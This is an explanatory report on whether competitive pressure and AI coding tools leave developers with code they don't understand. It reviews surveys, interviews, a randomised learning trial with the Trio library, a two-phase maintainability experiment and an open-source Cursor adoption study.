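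Amazon revised its guidance in October. Terk Terkowitz, a senior engineer there, called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity and warned that turning them into targets could raise costs and add needless complexity. Under the guidance, engineers who find that AI doesn't help with their work should document why and tell their manager. But Terkowitz also wrote that measures of AI adoption correlate well with results, and Osmonbekov reports that managers may still use them with care. Amazon engineers may therefore still have reason to worry about seeming reluctant to use AI.

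### Working faster without an order to do so

People may also speed up without being told to. Researchers at Berkeley's Haas School of Business spent eight months observing and interviewing staff at a US technology company with about 200 employees, and published their findings in Harvard Business Review in February 2026. After adopting AI, employees took on more tasks and worked faster and longer, though the company hadn't required them to use it. Some started prompting AI tools during lunch and breaks. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* (2026) adds that engineers at the company sometimes had to help colleagues finish software they had started building with AI.

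This complicates the claim that competition drives developers to skip understanding their code. The employees appear to have chosen to take on more work. Competition might still have mattered if they did so because they feared for their jobs or wanted to outdo their colleagues. The study covered a single company and had no similar company without AI for comparison, so it can't separate these explanations from enthusiasm for a new tool.

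Multitudes, a New Zealand company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, found a similar pattern across more than 500 developers. With AI, engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests on average, but submitted 19.6% more code outside their usual hours. Its founder, Lauren Peate, told Scientific American that people had felt additional pressure to get more done, and that this seemed to be contributing to the longer hours. Multitudes drew that explanation from interviews, and its data don't show that AI caused either change. If engineers were working longer, some of the extra pull requests came from the added hours rather than the tools.

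High expectations also reduce the time developers have to learn. Miller and colleagues (2026) interviewed 54 developers, one frequent and one infrequent user of AI tools from each of 27 teams. The frequent users were more willing to experiment and to persist when a tool failed. Miller and colleagues concluded that many organisations undermine the productivity gains they want by expecting them quickly without helping developers learn to use the tools. The interviews were about learning to use AI, not learning how a generated program works, but both take time that a manager who expects immediate results is unlikely to schedule.

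### What developers report about checking and deadlines

Sonar, which sells code analysis tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and found that 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to be correct. Only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded history). The other 52% sometimes committed it unchecked, and because only 4% of all respondents fully trusted AI code, at least 48% must have done so despite some distrust. Reviewing AI code took longer than reviewing colleagues' code, according to 38% of respondents.

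If AI code takes longer to review, developers who are short of time have more reason to skip the review. But the figures don't show that people skipped it because of deadlines. A developer might reasonably leave a trivial change unchecked or rely on automated tests. Sonar also benefits when companies worry about unchecked code, though that doesn't make the answers false.

In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Jahan, Alam and colleagues asked more directly what goes wrong. They surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026, recruited through social media and professional networks, and interviewed 20 of them in September. All 137 used AI for development, and 96.4% found it helpful or very helpful. Asked when AI tools failed most to reflect what a project required, 59.1% chose ambiguous requirements and 53.3% chose complex business logic. One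 interviewee had asked an AI tool for subscription tiers in an app, and the tool made up what each tier should include.

Time pressure appears in the results, but less prominently. From a list of management problems, 48.9% of respondents selected unrealistic productivity expectations, fewer than selected over-reliance on AI-generated solutions (58.4%), reduced knowledge sharing (54.7%) or inconsistent practices (51.1%). In addition, 47.4% had seen code reviews get worse. One respondent admitted submitting AI-generated code without review because of a deadline. An interviewee described a rushed project whose developers had supplied little documentation and left design decisions to the AI tool. The tool added unnecessary functions and repeated the same requests to other systems.

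Respondents also described, in their own words, a time when AI had caused technical debt or other problems. Jahan and colleagues sorted the 109 usable answers into 20 themes, the most common being rework, poor maintainability and code that didn't fit the project. Deadlines were not among the themes. This is only weak evidence against time pressure as a cause, because people asked what went wrong with AI-generated code will naturally describe the code rather than the schedule. The researchers acknowledge that participants may blame AI for problems that time pressure helped to cause.

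The interviews give a better sense of how developers end up not understanding their code. One developer generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of review, still hadn't looked at every file. Generating the code was so easy that such a backlog could have built up without a deadline, but a deadline would make it harder to clear. Of the 20 interviewees, 16 had struggled to work out why AI-generated code was written the way it was, and seven of them blamed missing comments or documentation.

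In the survey, 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verified AI-generated code, and 19 of the 20 interviewees said they learned about an unfamiliar task before delegating it. However, people tend to overstate good habits, and they can check that a program works without understanding it. One interviewee who had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology could confirm that it behaved correctly but couldn't verify the code.

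### Whether the speed reaches customers

Fast coding gives a firm a competitive advantage only if customers get something sooner. They did in Orosz's example of Claude Cowork, an AI system for office work that Anthropic built in 10 days. Microsoft hurried to respond but took two to three months to launch a rival product, and even then hadn't given customers full access. Orosz thinks shipping fast at acceptable quality makes business sense for Anthropic because it can fix problems afterwards and still be months ahead.

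The same article describes how that can harm users. For a time, anyone who began typing on Claude's website before the page had finished loading lost the first few words. Anthropic fixed the bug within three days after Orosz complained publicly. This fits the economic models in which releasing early and repairing later is worthwhile. It also suggests that a person or an agent could still work on the code, although a visible bug on the front page is an easy case.

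Broader evidence suggests that AI helps teams release more software but leaves them with more to fix. DORA, a Google research team that studies software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report. More than 80% said AI had increased their productivity. Teams that used more AI were also more likely to undo or patch changes after release, which DORA calls instability. This second finding is less favorable to Google, which sells AI coding tools. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told Scientific American that AI tends to improve what already works well and make existing problems more painful. If that is right, teams with weak testing and review account for much of the instability.

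A team that understands its code may still release a fault and repair it within an hour, so instability isn't the same as poor maintainability. DORA's data also come from a survey taken at one time, so they can't show whether AI caused the instability or whether teams that already rushed releases adopted AI more eagerly.

Developers can also badly misjudge their own speed. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The developers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. In February 2026, METR reported that developers were probably faster with newer tools, though it couldn't measure the gain reliably, partly because many developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. The earlier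 gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. Such a gap could also increase pressure on developers even if competition doesn't get fiercer. If managers set schedules by how fast AI feels, developers will run out of time, and the first thing they drop may be reading the code.

Almost all of this evidence on how firms respond to competition consists of self-reports and correlations. Nobody has run an experiment that varies how much market pressure a firm faces and then measures how long its developers spend understanding code. Researchers could instead use recent changes in company policy. If review times after September 2026 rose more at Meta than at a similar firm that kept counting tokens, that would be some evidence that managers' expectations had been shortening reviews. To link this to competition, researchers would also have to show that firms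 with more rivals set harsher expectations.

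## How developers lose track of code: a student team and a trial of learning

Storey, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria, taught an entreprenurship course in which student teams spent a semester building software products, moving fast to ship features and meet milestones. Around the eighth week, one team got stuck because even simple changes kept breaking something unexpected. The students blamed technical debt, by which they meant messy code, poor architecture and hurried work. But when Storey went through the problem with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together.

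In a blog post, Storey called this cognitive debt because the team's shared theory of its program, in Naur's sense, had fragmented or disappeared. Storey (2026) later added in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that the students had failed to write down or pass on the reasons for their decisions, so the team was also an example of intent debt.

This is one teacher's observation of one team, with no comparison group. Student projects stalled long before AI could write code, and Storey doesn't report how much of this team's code came from AI. Storey concedes that the code may have been messy, so the students' explanation could be partly right. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare teams with equally messy code but different levels of understanding of it.

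The pressure on these students came from course milestones rather than competitors. Storey thinks they were right to care more about quick feedback on their ideas than about technical debt. But in week eight the team was still building on its early work, so not understanding that work was already causing problems.

### How the three debts feed one another

According to Storey, technical debt is in the code, cognitive debt is in people's heads, and intent debt is in missing or outdated documents, tests and other records. Each kind can add to the others.

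Suppose an online shop's program holds large refunds for two days so that staff can check for fraud, but nobody recorded the reason. That missing record is intent debt, and it leads to cognitive debt when a newcomer takes the delay for a mistake. The newcomer then adds a second route that pays refunds at once, a poor design choice that creates technical debt. The second route makes the refund code harder for everyone to follow, which adds to the cognitive debt. When a manager asks for a written description of how refunds work, nobody understands them well enough to write a correct one, so the intent debt grows too.

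Storey thinks AI could reduce technical debt by refactoring code and writing tests, while making the other two debts grow faster. Developers have to form some idea of how code works to write it by hand, even if it's messy, but they may accept the same code from an AI tool without doing so. Intent debt is also hard to fix late. A team can clean up code months afterwards, but it may be unable to recover the reason for a decision once everyone has forgotten it. Storey thinks asking AI to write the missing documentation can make things worse if it leaves the team with an explanation that nobody has thought through.

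A team can look for several warning signs:

- Developers are reluctant to change the system because they don't trust their understanding of it.
- Someone makes a change expecting one result and gets another.
- New members take a long time to become useful, even with documentation.
- People lose track of who knows what, and ask an AI tool instead of a colleague.
- Only one or two people understand the system, and the others worry about them leaving.

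These signs are useful for starting a conversation, but they don't measure the debt. Developers who understand a system well may still hesitate because it handles payments and mistakes are expensive.

Some readers of the blog post, including Michael Würsch, replied that cognitive debt is just a failure of good engineering, and that clear specifications, thorough reviews and testing should prevent it. Storey agreed in principle but said that incentives are changing, because AI makes it easy for a program to grow faster than a team's understanding of it. When startups race to learn, or large companies push staff to adopt AI, Storey added, rebuilding that understanding can seem like too much work and is easy to put off. This would explain how market pressure could make AI-generated code harder to understand and maintain, but Storey offers it as an observation and doesn't test it.

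### Delegating a task and surrendering judgement

Developers have always handed work to tools without losing their understanding of a program. Storey calls this cognitive offloading and gives a spell-checker as an example. Storey also uses the term cognitive surrender, taken from the researchers Shaw and Nave, to mean adopting an AI system's output with hardly any scrutiny.

With the same request, a developer can either delegate a task or give up judging the result. A developer delegates when they ask for a function that sorts invoices by date, know what the sorted list should look like and check a few awkward cases. Another developer might paste an error message into a chat window and accept whatever change makes the message go away, without judging whether the change is right. That developer wouldn't notice if the change merely hid the fault.

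According to Storey, Shaw and Nave found that surrender raises people's confidence even when the AI is wrong. If that happens in software teams, developers will overestimate how well they understand a system, so asking them won't reveal the problem. Storey also acknowledges that people sometimes surrender deliberately to save time, but a manager can weigh that choice against a deadline only if someone admits to it.

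### An illustration of how the gap grows

As an example with invented figures, suppose a team accepts 6,000 lines of AI-generated code a week and comes to understand 2,500 of them. The code it doesn't understand grows by 3,500 lines a week, so after 12 weeks nobody can explain 42,000 of the 72,000 lines. If the team came to understand 5,000 lines a week instead, that number would be 12,000 after 12 weeks.

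That volume is plausible. One engineer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* hadn't personally written any code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines, or roughly 4,000 a week.

The debt depends on the difference between two rates, so a team can read more code than before and still fall further behind. If the first team doubled both its output and its reading, it would accept 12,000 lines a week and understand 5,000. After 12 weeks, it would have 84,000 unexplained lines instead of 42,000.

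The sum leaves out forgetting. If each week the team forgot 5% of the code it had understood by the end of the previous week, the slower readers would have about 49,000 unexplained lines after 12 weeks, and the faster readers about 26,000. Forgetting more than doubles the faster readers' total because they understand more code and so forget more of it.

Other omissions make the sum too pessimistic. Teams delete code, and deleting 10,000 lines that nobody has read removes that debt without anyone having to learn them. Some code, such as a script run once, never needs explaining. Lines are also a crude unit, because a developer may understand a thousand repetitive lines in a minute but need a day for twenty lines that control who can see a customer's medical records.

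Storey suggests that teams might require at least one person to understand each AI-generated change fully before it ships. In the illustration, a team that could understand only 2,500 lines a week would have to ship that many rather than 6,000. A rival without the rule could ship more than twice as much, at least until it got stuck. So competition could make the rule hard to keep, even if everyone at the firm thought it was sensible.

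### A trial of learning a new library

The illustration depends on people learning less about code when AI writes it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a version of this idea in a randomised trial, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. The result went against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, employs Tamkin and supported Shen's research through a fellowship programme.

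The trial's 52 participants programmed in Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do other work while it waits for something. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, though more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks. In one, they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. In the other, they wrote a function that fetched records and handled missing ones.

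Half the participants could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete, correct solutions on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Shen and Tamkin asked everyone to work as fast as possible, then gave them a 14-question quiz without AI. The participants knew the quiz was coming.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The true gap may be slightly smaller, since the paper gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, but it was statistically significant either way. The AI group took about 23 minutes on average, compared with about 25 for the other group, but that difference wasn't significant. The time limit may have hidden some of the AI group's speed advantage, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second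 task, while everyone with AI finished it.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, such as starting an operation and never waiting for its result, so fixing them taught people what the quiz later tested. The researchers' preregistered plan didn't include the breakdown by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

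Debugging is also the skill a developer needs most when generated code goes wrong. In this trial, the people who relied on AI got less practice at it because the assistant's code usually worked.

### Which ways of using AI preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
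|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

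The people in the first and fourth rows got their code in much the same way. The main difference was that those in the first row then asked about it, and they took about four and a half minutes longer. The first row describes only two people, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may be better learners anyway. Anthropic therefore makes no causal claim about these groups. If a few minutes of questions did reliably produce the difference between them, a deadline that led people to skip the questions would do the firm more harm than good.

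People who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same. So slowing developers down helps only if they spend the extra time thinking about the code.

The trial can't show whether pressure makes people delegate more, because everyone was told to hurry. Shen and Tamkin suspect that deadlines and pressure from employers do lead people to delegate more. A follow-up could test this by telling half the participants to hurry and the other half to take as long as they liked, and counting how many in each group asked for explanations.

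### From an hour's learning to knowledge of a codebase

The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the trial is good evidence that access to the assistant lowered scores on this quiz. It is unclear whether the gap would have lasted. People who learned Trio by hand might have forgotten most of it within a month. On a real project, those who used AI would have returned to the code many times and might have caught up when something broke.

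Knowing a library is also different from knowing a codebase. A developer who forgets how Trio works can look it up in the public documentation, but no manual is likely to explain why a particular company holds refunds for two days. The loss could be more serious in a codebase because developers have less documentation to consult. It could also be less serious, because developers who work in the same system every day have far more chances to learn it.

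Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less participation. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap in the evidence. Controlled trials can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. Companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people, but record what they do with skills they already have. Nobody yet has a way to measure learning on a large scale. For codebases, a useful study would have developers build part of a real system, with or without AI, and then change it three months later.

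A separate study of programming students, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT: Higher Performance, Lower Retention, and Reduced Ownership* (2026), had results consistent with the trial's. Students who used ChatGPT regarded 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% for students who could use Google but not AI. Eleven of the 29 ChatGPT users named ChatGPT as the main author or a co-author. These answers may be accurate, and people can study code they didn't write. But on a team, someone who doesn't regard the code as theirs may be less inclined to learn it or take responsibility for it when it fails.

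### A larger program, and a different result

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, used a task closer to real maintenance. They gave 21 students the code for an online shop, about 250 files, and asked them to add user registration, which meant changing at least five files. Eleven could use ChatGPT and ten could not. All of them then had to add a login feature with no AI and no web access. After each task, they drew a diagram of the system and answered questions about how it worked.

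On average, AI made little difference to understanding. The AI group scored 0.59 out of 1 for comprehension, and the other group 0.62. This seems to conflict with Shen and Tamkin's result, but a study of 21 people could easily have missed a gap of the size they found.

The researchers then sorted the students by how much they depended on AI. Three were "self-sufficient" and could do everything themselves. Ten were "understanding-gated". They worked out the system and planned the change themselves but tended to need AI to carry it out. The other eight were "AI-steered" and depended on AI to understand the system or plan the change. The AI-steered students averaged 0.36 for comprehension, about half what the others scored. Five of these students had ChatGPT, and four of the five completed the first task, but none completed the second.

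Alakmeh and colleagues warn that success with AI can hide a growing comprehension debt. The study supports well the claim that success can hide poor understanding, since four students produced working features in a system they largely couldn't describe. But the comparison between groups is partly circular, because the researchers used the students' diagrams and answers to help decide who belonged in which group. Three of the eight "AI-steered" students also had no AI during the study, so using ChatGPT on the task can't explain their poor understanding. The label probably reflects weak programming skills as well as reliance on AI. The researchers also acknowledge that a single session can't show debt accumulating.

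Ahmad's diary study, *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, follows students for longer. The 207 students worked in teams of four to six for eight weeks, mostly on Android apps for tracking moods and steps. Some accepted code they didn't understand, and some pasted fragments into a chatbot that couldn't see the rest of the project and got back code that didn't fit. Some relied on AI so much that they put less effort into working things out. Others missed wrong answers because they didn't know enough to check them.

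These habits can reinforce each other. Students who turn to AI because they don't know a subject can't check its answers, and relying on those answers keeps them from learning the subject. Ahmad argues that telling them to "verify AI outputs" doesn't solve this, because checking is itself a skill. Other students avoided the problem by asking for explanations or rewriting generated code until they understood it.

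Ahmad also points out that rushing is rational when a course rewards only finished features, and recommends that teachers grade students on explaining their code. The same reasoning applies to a company that rewards staff only for shipping. The diaries can't show how much incentives mattered, though, because all the students took the same course and no team had to work without AI.

### Professionals who knew what they were putting off

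The professionals in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* were often well aware of the problem. Between February and May 2026, the researchers interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software work. These people came from 12 organisations, and most worked at large technology companies. The researchers then surveyed 80 others.

One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had "started to give up" on reading them. Another described a backlog of unreviewed changes that colleagues had produced quickly. A third knew there was a "landmine" in some AI-generated code but felt they had to keep moving forward. The researchers attribute this to sustained pressure to deliver.

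The third account comes closest in this evidence to the mechanism that critics of hurried AI coding describe, because a developer under pressure knowingly put off understanding the code. But it is one person's account, and the pressure could have come from an internal schedule rather than a rival's product. People who build coding agents may also accept generated code more readily than most.

The interviews also support parts of Storey's model. One engineer found the same thousand lines in two places, along with an unused function. The AI tool had left the old version in, so anyone reading the code had to understand both versions, and the technical debt added to cognitive debt. Another engineer sometimes had to ask a colleague why code was written a certain way, and noted that an AI model can't do this. If the colleague leaves and nobody has recorded the reason, the next engineer can't ask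 either.

Some teams responded by handing maintenance back to AI. When a bug appeared in code that nobody understood, one interviewee had an AI tool diagnose and fix it, then ran tests to check that the rest of the program still worked. In the survey, 53.9% of respondents rated this approach effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices covered. People can do without understanding the code only as long as the tool can fix the bugs. More respondents, 67.1%, approved of keeping good specifications and tests so that AI could regenerate the code when necessary.

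Other practitioners say they didn't notice their comprehension debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, a review of 76 practitioner sources such as blog posts, found that it can build up unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. Each account is probably true of some developers, and the two call for different remedies. Developers who know they don't understand the code may need only time in the schedule to deal with it. More time won't help those who wrongly believe they understand it, unless something first reveals their mistake.

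### When the record of authorship misleads

Companies have traditionally used version history, the record of who changed which code, to estimate who understands a system. One common measure is the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. In a 2016 study of 133 popular projects, about two-thirds had a truck factor of two or less.

In *The Substrate Collapse*, Wheeler (2026) argues that AI has broken such measures. They rely on the assumption that people understand the code they wrote, which was roughly true when someone had to write it by hand. Now an agent can write a module and a person can approve it after careful study, a quick skim or no reading, and the version history may look the same in each case.

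Suppose six engineers each approve agent-written changes to every part of a billing system without reading them. None of them understands the system, but the change history lists all six as contributors to every part, so it seems that any one of them could maintain it alone. A firm that used this history to estimate the cost of future repairs would arrive at a figure far too low. It would also miss one of Storey's warning signs, that only one or two people understand the system.

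Wheeler also claims that the truck factor of an AI-generated codebase is meaningless, and that no reweighting of the record, such as giving more credit for longer reviews, could make it meaningful. This is too strong, because engineers with the same record could have any level of understanding and the record may still be informative on average. An engineer who has approved 200 changes to the billing system has probably learned more about it than a colleague who has never opened it. How much more is an empirical question, and Wheeler presents no new data on it.

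Wheeler makes a testable prediction about systems built mostly with AI. Some of these systems will have a healthy truck factor but developers who do badly on tests of their understanding. Wheeler expects them to take longer to recover from unfamiliar failures, and expects the truck factor not to predict the slower recovery. If the truck factor still predicted recovery as well as it used to, the argument would fail.

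The full test isn't possible yet because no one has a reliable way to measure how well a whole team understands a whole system. A company could start smaller by asking engineers to predict what a part of the system will do with an unusual input, or to find where a particular change belongs, and then comparing their answers with what the version history suggests they know. Engineers might cram for such a test if their pay depended on it, so keeping the scores out of performance reviews would make the results more accurate.

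## A controlled experiment that found no loss of maintainability

People often maintain code they had no part in writing. They start with no understanding of it, whether or not AI helped write it, so their work depends on how quickly they can learn enough to change it. Borg and colleagues tested whether code written with AI help is harder for other people to change, in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards, and published the final paper in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2026.

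Participants played consultants taking over a recipe website from another firm. The site ran on about 2,000 lines of Java, which the researchers had deliberately written badly and planted a bug in. In phase 1, developers added a filter for total preparation time, producing 39 working solutions with AI and 37 without. In phase 2, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new developers, who had to add a filter for cost per serving without AI. Seventy-five of the new developers submitted working code.

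### Timing a change instead of counting warnings

A static analysis warning only predicts that developers will have trouble changing the code, while timing them shows whether they do, and the results can differ. In phase 2, 55% of the developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex method worse, compared with 31% of those who extended code written without AI. They were also more likely to add a long compound condition (18% against 3%). But the same group removed complex methods more often and didn't take longer to finish, so the added smells alone don't show that AI left the code harder to build on.

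The researchers also measured quality with CodeHealth, CodeScene's score out of 10. They averaged the score across the program's files, giving larger files more weight. CodeScene tuned the metric for large commercial systems, so the researchers made two of its rules stricter to detect differences in a small program.

The completion times are useful partly because they don't depend on a metric that the lead author's employer, CodeScene, sells. Three of the other authors are consultants at Equal Experts, which sells AI-accelerated software development. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), which applies the metric to 465 agent-written pull requests, declares the same tie to CodeScene.

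### What happened when new developers took over

| Phase 2 result | AI-assisted code | Other code | Difference (95% interval) | Bayesian estimate for habitual AI users' code (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 min | 173 min | −37 min (−90 to +38) | −12.6% (−46% to +33%) |
| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) | +0.10 (+0.02 to +0.19) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) | About +1 point, not significant |

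Test coverage is the share of the code's lines that run during its tests. None of the simple differences between the groups was statistically significant. The developers also rated their own productivity similarly, at 3.95 out of 5 for those with AI-assisted code and 4.06 for the others.

The last column comes from a Bayesian analysis, which starts with an assumption about the likely effect and revises it using the data. It estimates how AI affected the next developer's time when the original author was a habitual AI user, adjusting for that author's skill in Java. The best estimate is that the next developer needed 12.6% less time, but the interval includes large savings and large delays. When the researchers started from a pessimistic assumption, the probability that AI-assisted code was quicker to change fell from 76% to under 40%, so the data are too weak to settle the question for a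 sceptic.

The CodeHealth advantage remained under all the starting assumptions, but it was only a tenth of a point, and the original author's skill in Java made a bigger difference.

### How much harm the result can rule out

"No significant difference" means that chance could easily explain the gap between the groups, not that the two kinds of code are equally easy to change. A small experiment will often miss a real difference. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in phase 2, to give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). With 75 people, they had about a 57% chance of detecting an effect of that size and a 17% chance of detecting a small one (a fifth of a standard deviation).

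The interval for the difference in median time extends to 38 minutes longer for AI-assisted code, or 22% more than the other group's 173 minutes. The Bayesian interval extends to 33% more. It is therefore unlikely that AI help made the next developer take 50% longer, but an increase of about 20% is compatible with the data.

A 20% slowdown in later changes could outweigh the time AI saves. Suppose a feature takes three hours to write by hand and AI cuts that by 30%, saving 54 minutes. If later changes that would have taken three hours take 20% longer, each adds 36 minutes, and two of them more than cancel the saving.

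The intervals for CodeHealth and test coverage are much narrower, but they offer limited reassurance because both measures describe the whole program. The typical developer in phase 2 changed only about four of its roughly 50 files, so one badly written method would hardly affect the average.

Completion time had a similar problem, because much of it had little to do with the inherited code. Many participants had to learn an unfamiliar Java framework or struggled to set up their computers. One person who reported spending an hour and a half thought the code changes had taken less than five minutes. Nearly half of participants also took breaks, so the researchers largely replaced recorded times with participants' own estimates. Random assignment should spread these problems fairly evenly between the groups, but they still add noise that could hide a modest difference.

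Two-thirds of the 225 people assigned to phase 2 never submitted a working solution. If some of them gave up because the code was hard to follow, the results leave out the worst cases. There is little sign that more people gave up on AI-assisted code. The researchers invited about three people for each phase 1 solution, so the groups must have started at similar sizes, and 40 people finished with AI-assisted code compared with 35 with code written without AI.

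### Faster writing, and sometimes far more code

In phase 1, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI. For habitual AI users, the researchers estimated a speedup of 55.9%. These figures are weaker evidence than the phase 2 results because the researchers didn't assign AI use at random. They gave it to people who already liked working with it, partly so that participants would follow the rules. The estimate for habitual users accounts for the AI group having fewer advanced Java developers, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

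The median participant with AI added 123 lines, compared with 166 for the median participant without it. But four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four, a Java beginner who pushed the AI tool as far as possible, added 10,788 lines to a program that began with about 2,000. Roughly 90% of the added lines were comments, tests and a large styling library.

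That enormous solution got the second-highest CodeHealth score in phase 1. Adding thousands of tidy lines raises the average, even though it gives the next developer more to read. The developer who extended it in phase 2 spent five and a half hours, more than twice the group's median. That developer was also unusually thorough and finished with the best test coverage in phase 2, so the extra time may have gone into improving the code rather than understanding it.

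In phase 1, 23% of the AI users introduced duplicated code, compared with 11% of the others. AI users were better at untangling one messy search method that everyone had to change, but developers without AI more often moved code to a more suitable part of the program. The groups were small, and Borg and colleagues don't treat these differences as effects of AI. They warn that reckless use of AI could bloat codebases and build up cognitive debt, but the experiment didn't test either risk.

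### A test without haste

The work took place between October 2024 and January 2025. GitHub Copilot was the most popular tool, followed by ChatGPT and Cursor, an AI code editor. The researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an agent. Each solution went through only one round of changes, so the experiment couldn't detect problems that build up over months. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of writing software mainly by prompting AI, also found little evidence about long-term code quality, which only 9 of its 175 sources reported on.

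Participants had no commercial deadline either. The fictional client asked for code that was "easy to read and maintain", and some people spent hours improving parts of the program they could have left alone. The researchers recruited partly through co-author Dave Farley's YouTube channel about good software engineering, whose viewers probably care more about quality than the average developer does. The experiment therefore tested AI-assisted code written by people with the time and inclination to do it well, which is nearly the opposite of the conditions at a firm racing a rival.

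### What happens when agents write the code

No one seems to have run a full replication yet, with agents writing the code and people maintaining it. It would be harder to run now, since METR (2026) found that more developers were refusing to join a study that might make them work without AI. But people still do most of the maintenance. They made 87.7% of the changes to agent-written code in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) and about 83% in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026). Some of these people may have used AI without recording it.

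In the closest experiment with people, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), students extended their own code. This is the website study in which students who used an agent understood their code less well than those who used a chatbot. The agent users had built better first versions. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with help only from the chatbot, which gave short, generic examples. Agent users did slightly better, but worse once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first versions. Starting from better code helped them, but their poorer understanding of it made adding features harder.

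Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used agents as the maintainers in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed parts of real programs and had agents write replacements that passed the existing tests. An agent then attempted the same follow-up task on both the agent-written version and the human original. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it succeeded less often on the agent-written version, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. The usual measures of complexity and size mostly failed to explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors were better predictors.

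Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents sequences of three changes to make to real Python programs. The agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own earlier changes instead of the original developers'. But in two-thirds of cases, the agents' earlier work had already broken something the tests checked. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the next task still needed doing, the disadvantage disappeared, with an estimated difference of 2.7 points in favour of the agents' own code (interval −0.5 to +6.1).

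Patel and colleagues found a gap even in code that passed its tests, so the two studies don't fully agree. This may be because tests miss some faults, and an agent that inherits a subtle error in input checking will struggle with it however clean the code looks. In both studies, the trouble seems to come more from faults in the code than from its organisation. Borg and colleagues passed on only solutions that met their acceptance tests, which may be one reason their phase 2 developers had so little trouble. A firm that skips checks to release sooner would remove that filter.

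The experiment is evidence against the broad claim that AI help by itself makes code much harder for other people to change. Harm could still come from generating far more code than anyone needs, repeating it across a program, or shipping it before anyone has checked it properly. Market pressure could plausibly encourage all three, but these problems would take longer than one afternoon's task to show up, so it would be better to look for them in projects that developers have worked on for months.

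## Open-source projects before and after adopting Cursor

Problems that build up over months should show in a project's history, and open-source projects publish theirs. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 806 projects that had started using the AI code editor Cursor. All were on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

Many developers who use Cursor add a file of instructions for it to their project, and GitHub records the date. He and colleagues treated the first such file as the moment of adoption, since outsiders can't see directly when developers start using the tool. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, while it was changing from an editor with a chat window into an agent that could plan and carry out changes across many files. To leave out toy projects, the researchers required at least 10 stars,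 which work like bookmarks from other GitHub users. Most of the projects were still small, and half had three contributors or fewer.

Open-source projects usually face little market pressure, and the researchers didn't record which of these projects had commercial rivals. Their results therefore can't show whether competition leads developers to neglect their code, but they are relevant to whether AI makes code harder to understand and whether that slows down later work.

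### Estimating what would have happened without Cursor

Programs tend to grow and get messier whether or not anyone uses AI, so simply comparing each project before and after adoption would overstate Cursor's effect. He et al. used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another.

Suppose a project's static analysis warnings go from 100 to 150 in the six months after it adopts Cursor, while a similar project without Cursor goes from 80 to 100. The adopter gained 50 warnings and the other project gained 20, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 30 additional warnings. The projects can start at different levels because the method compares only the changes.

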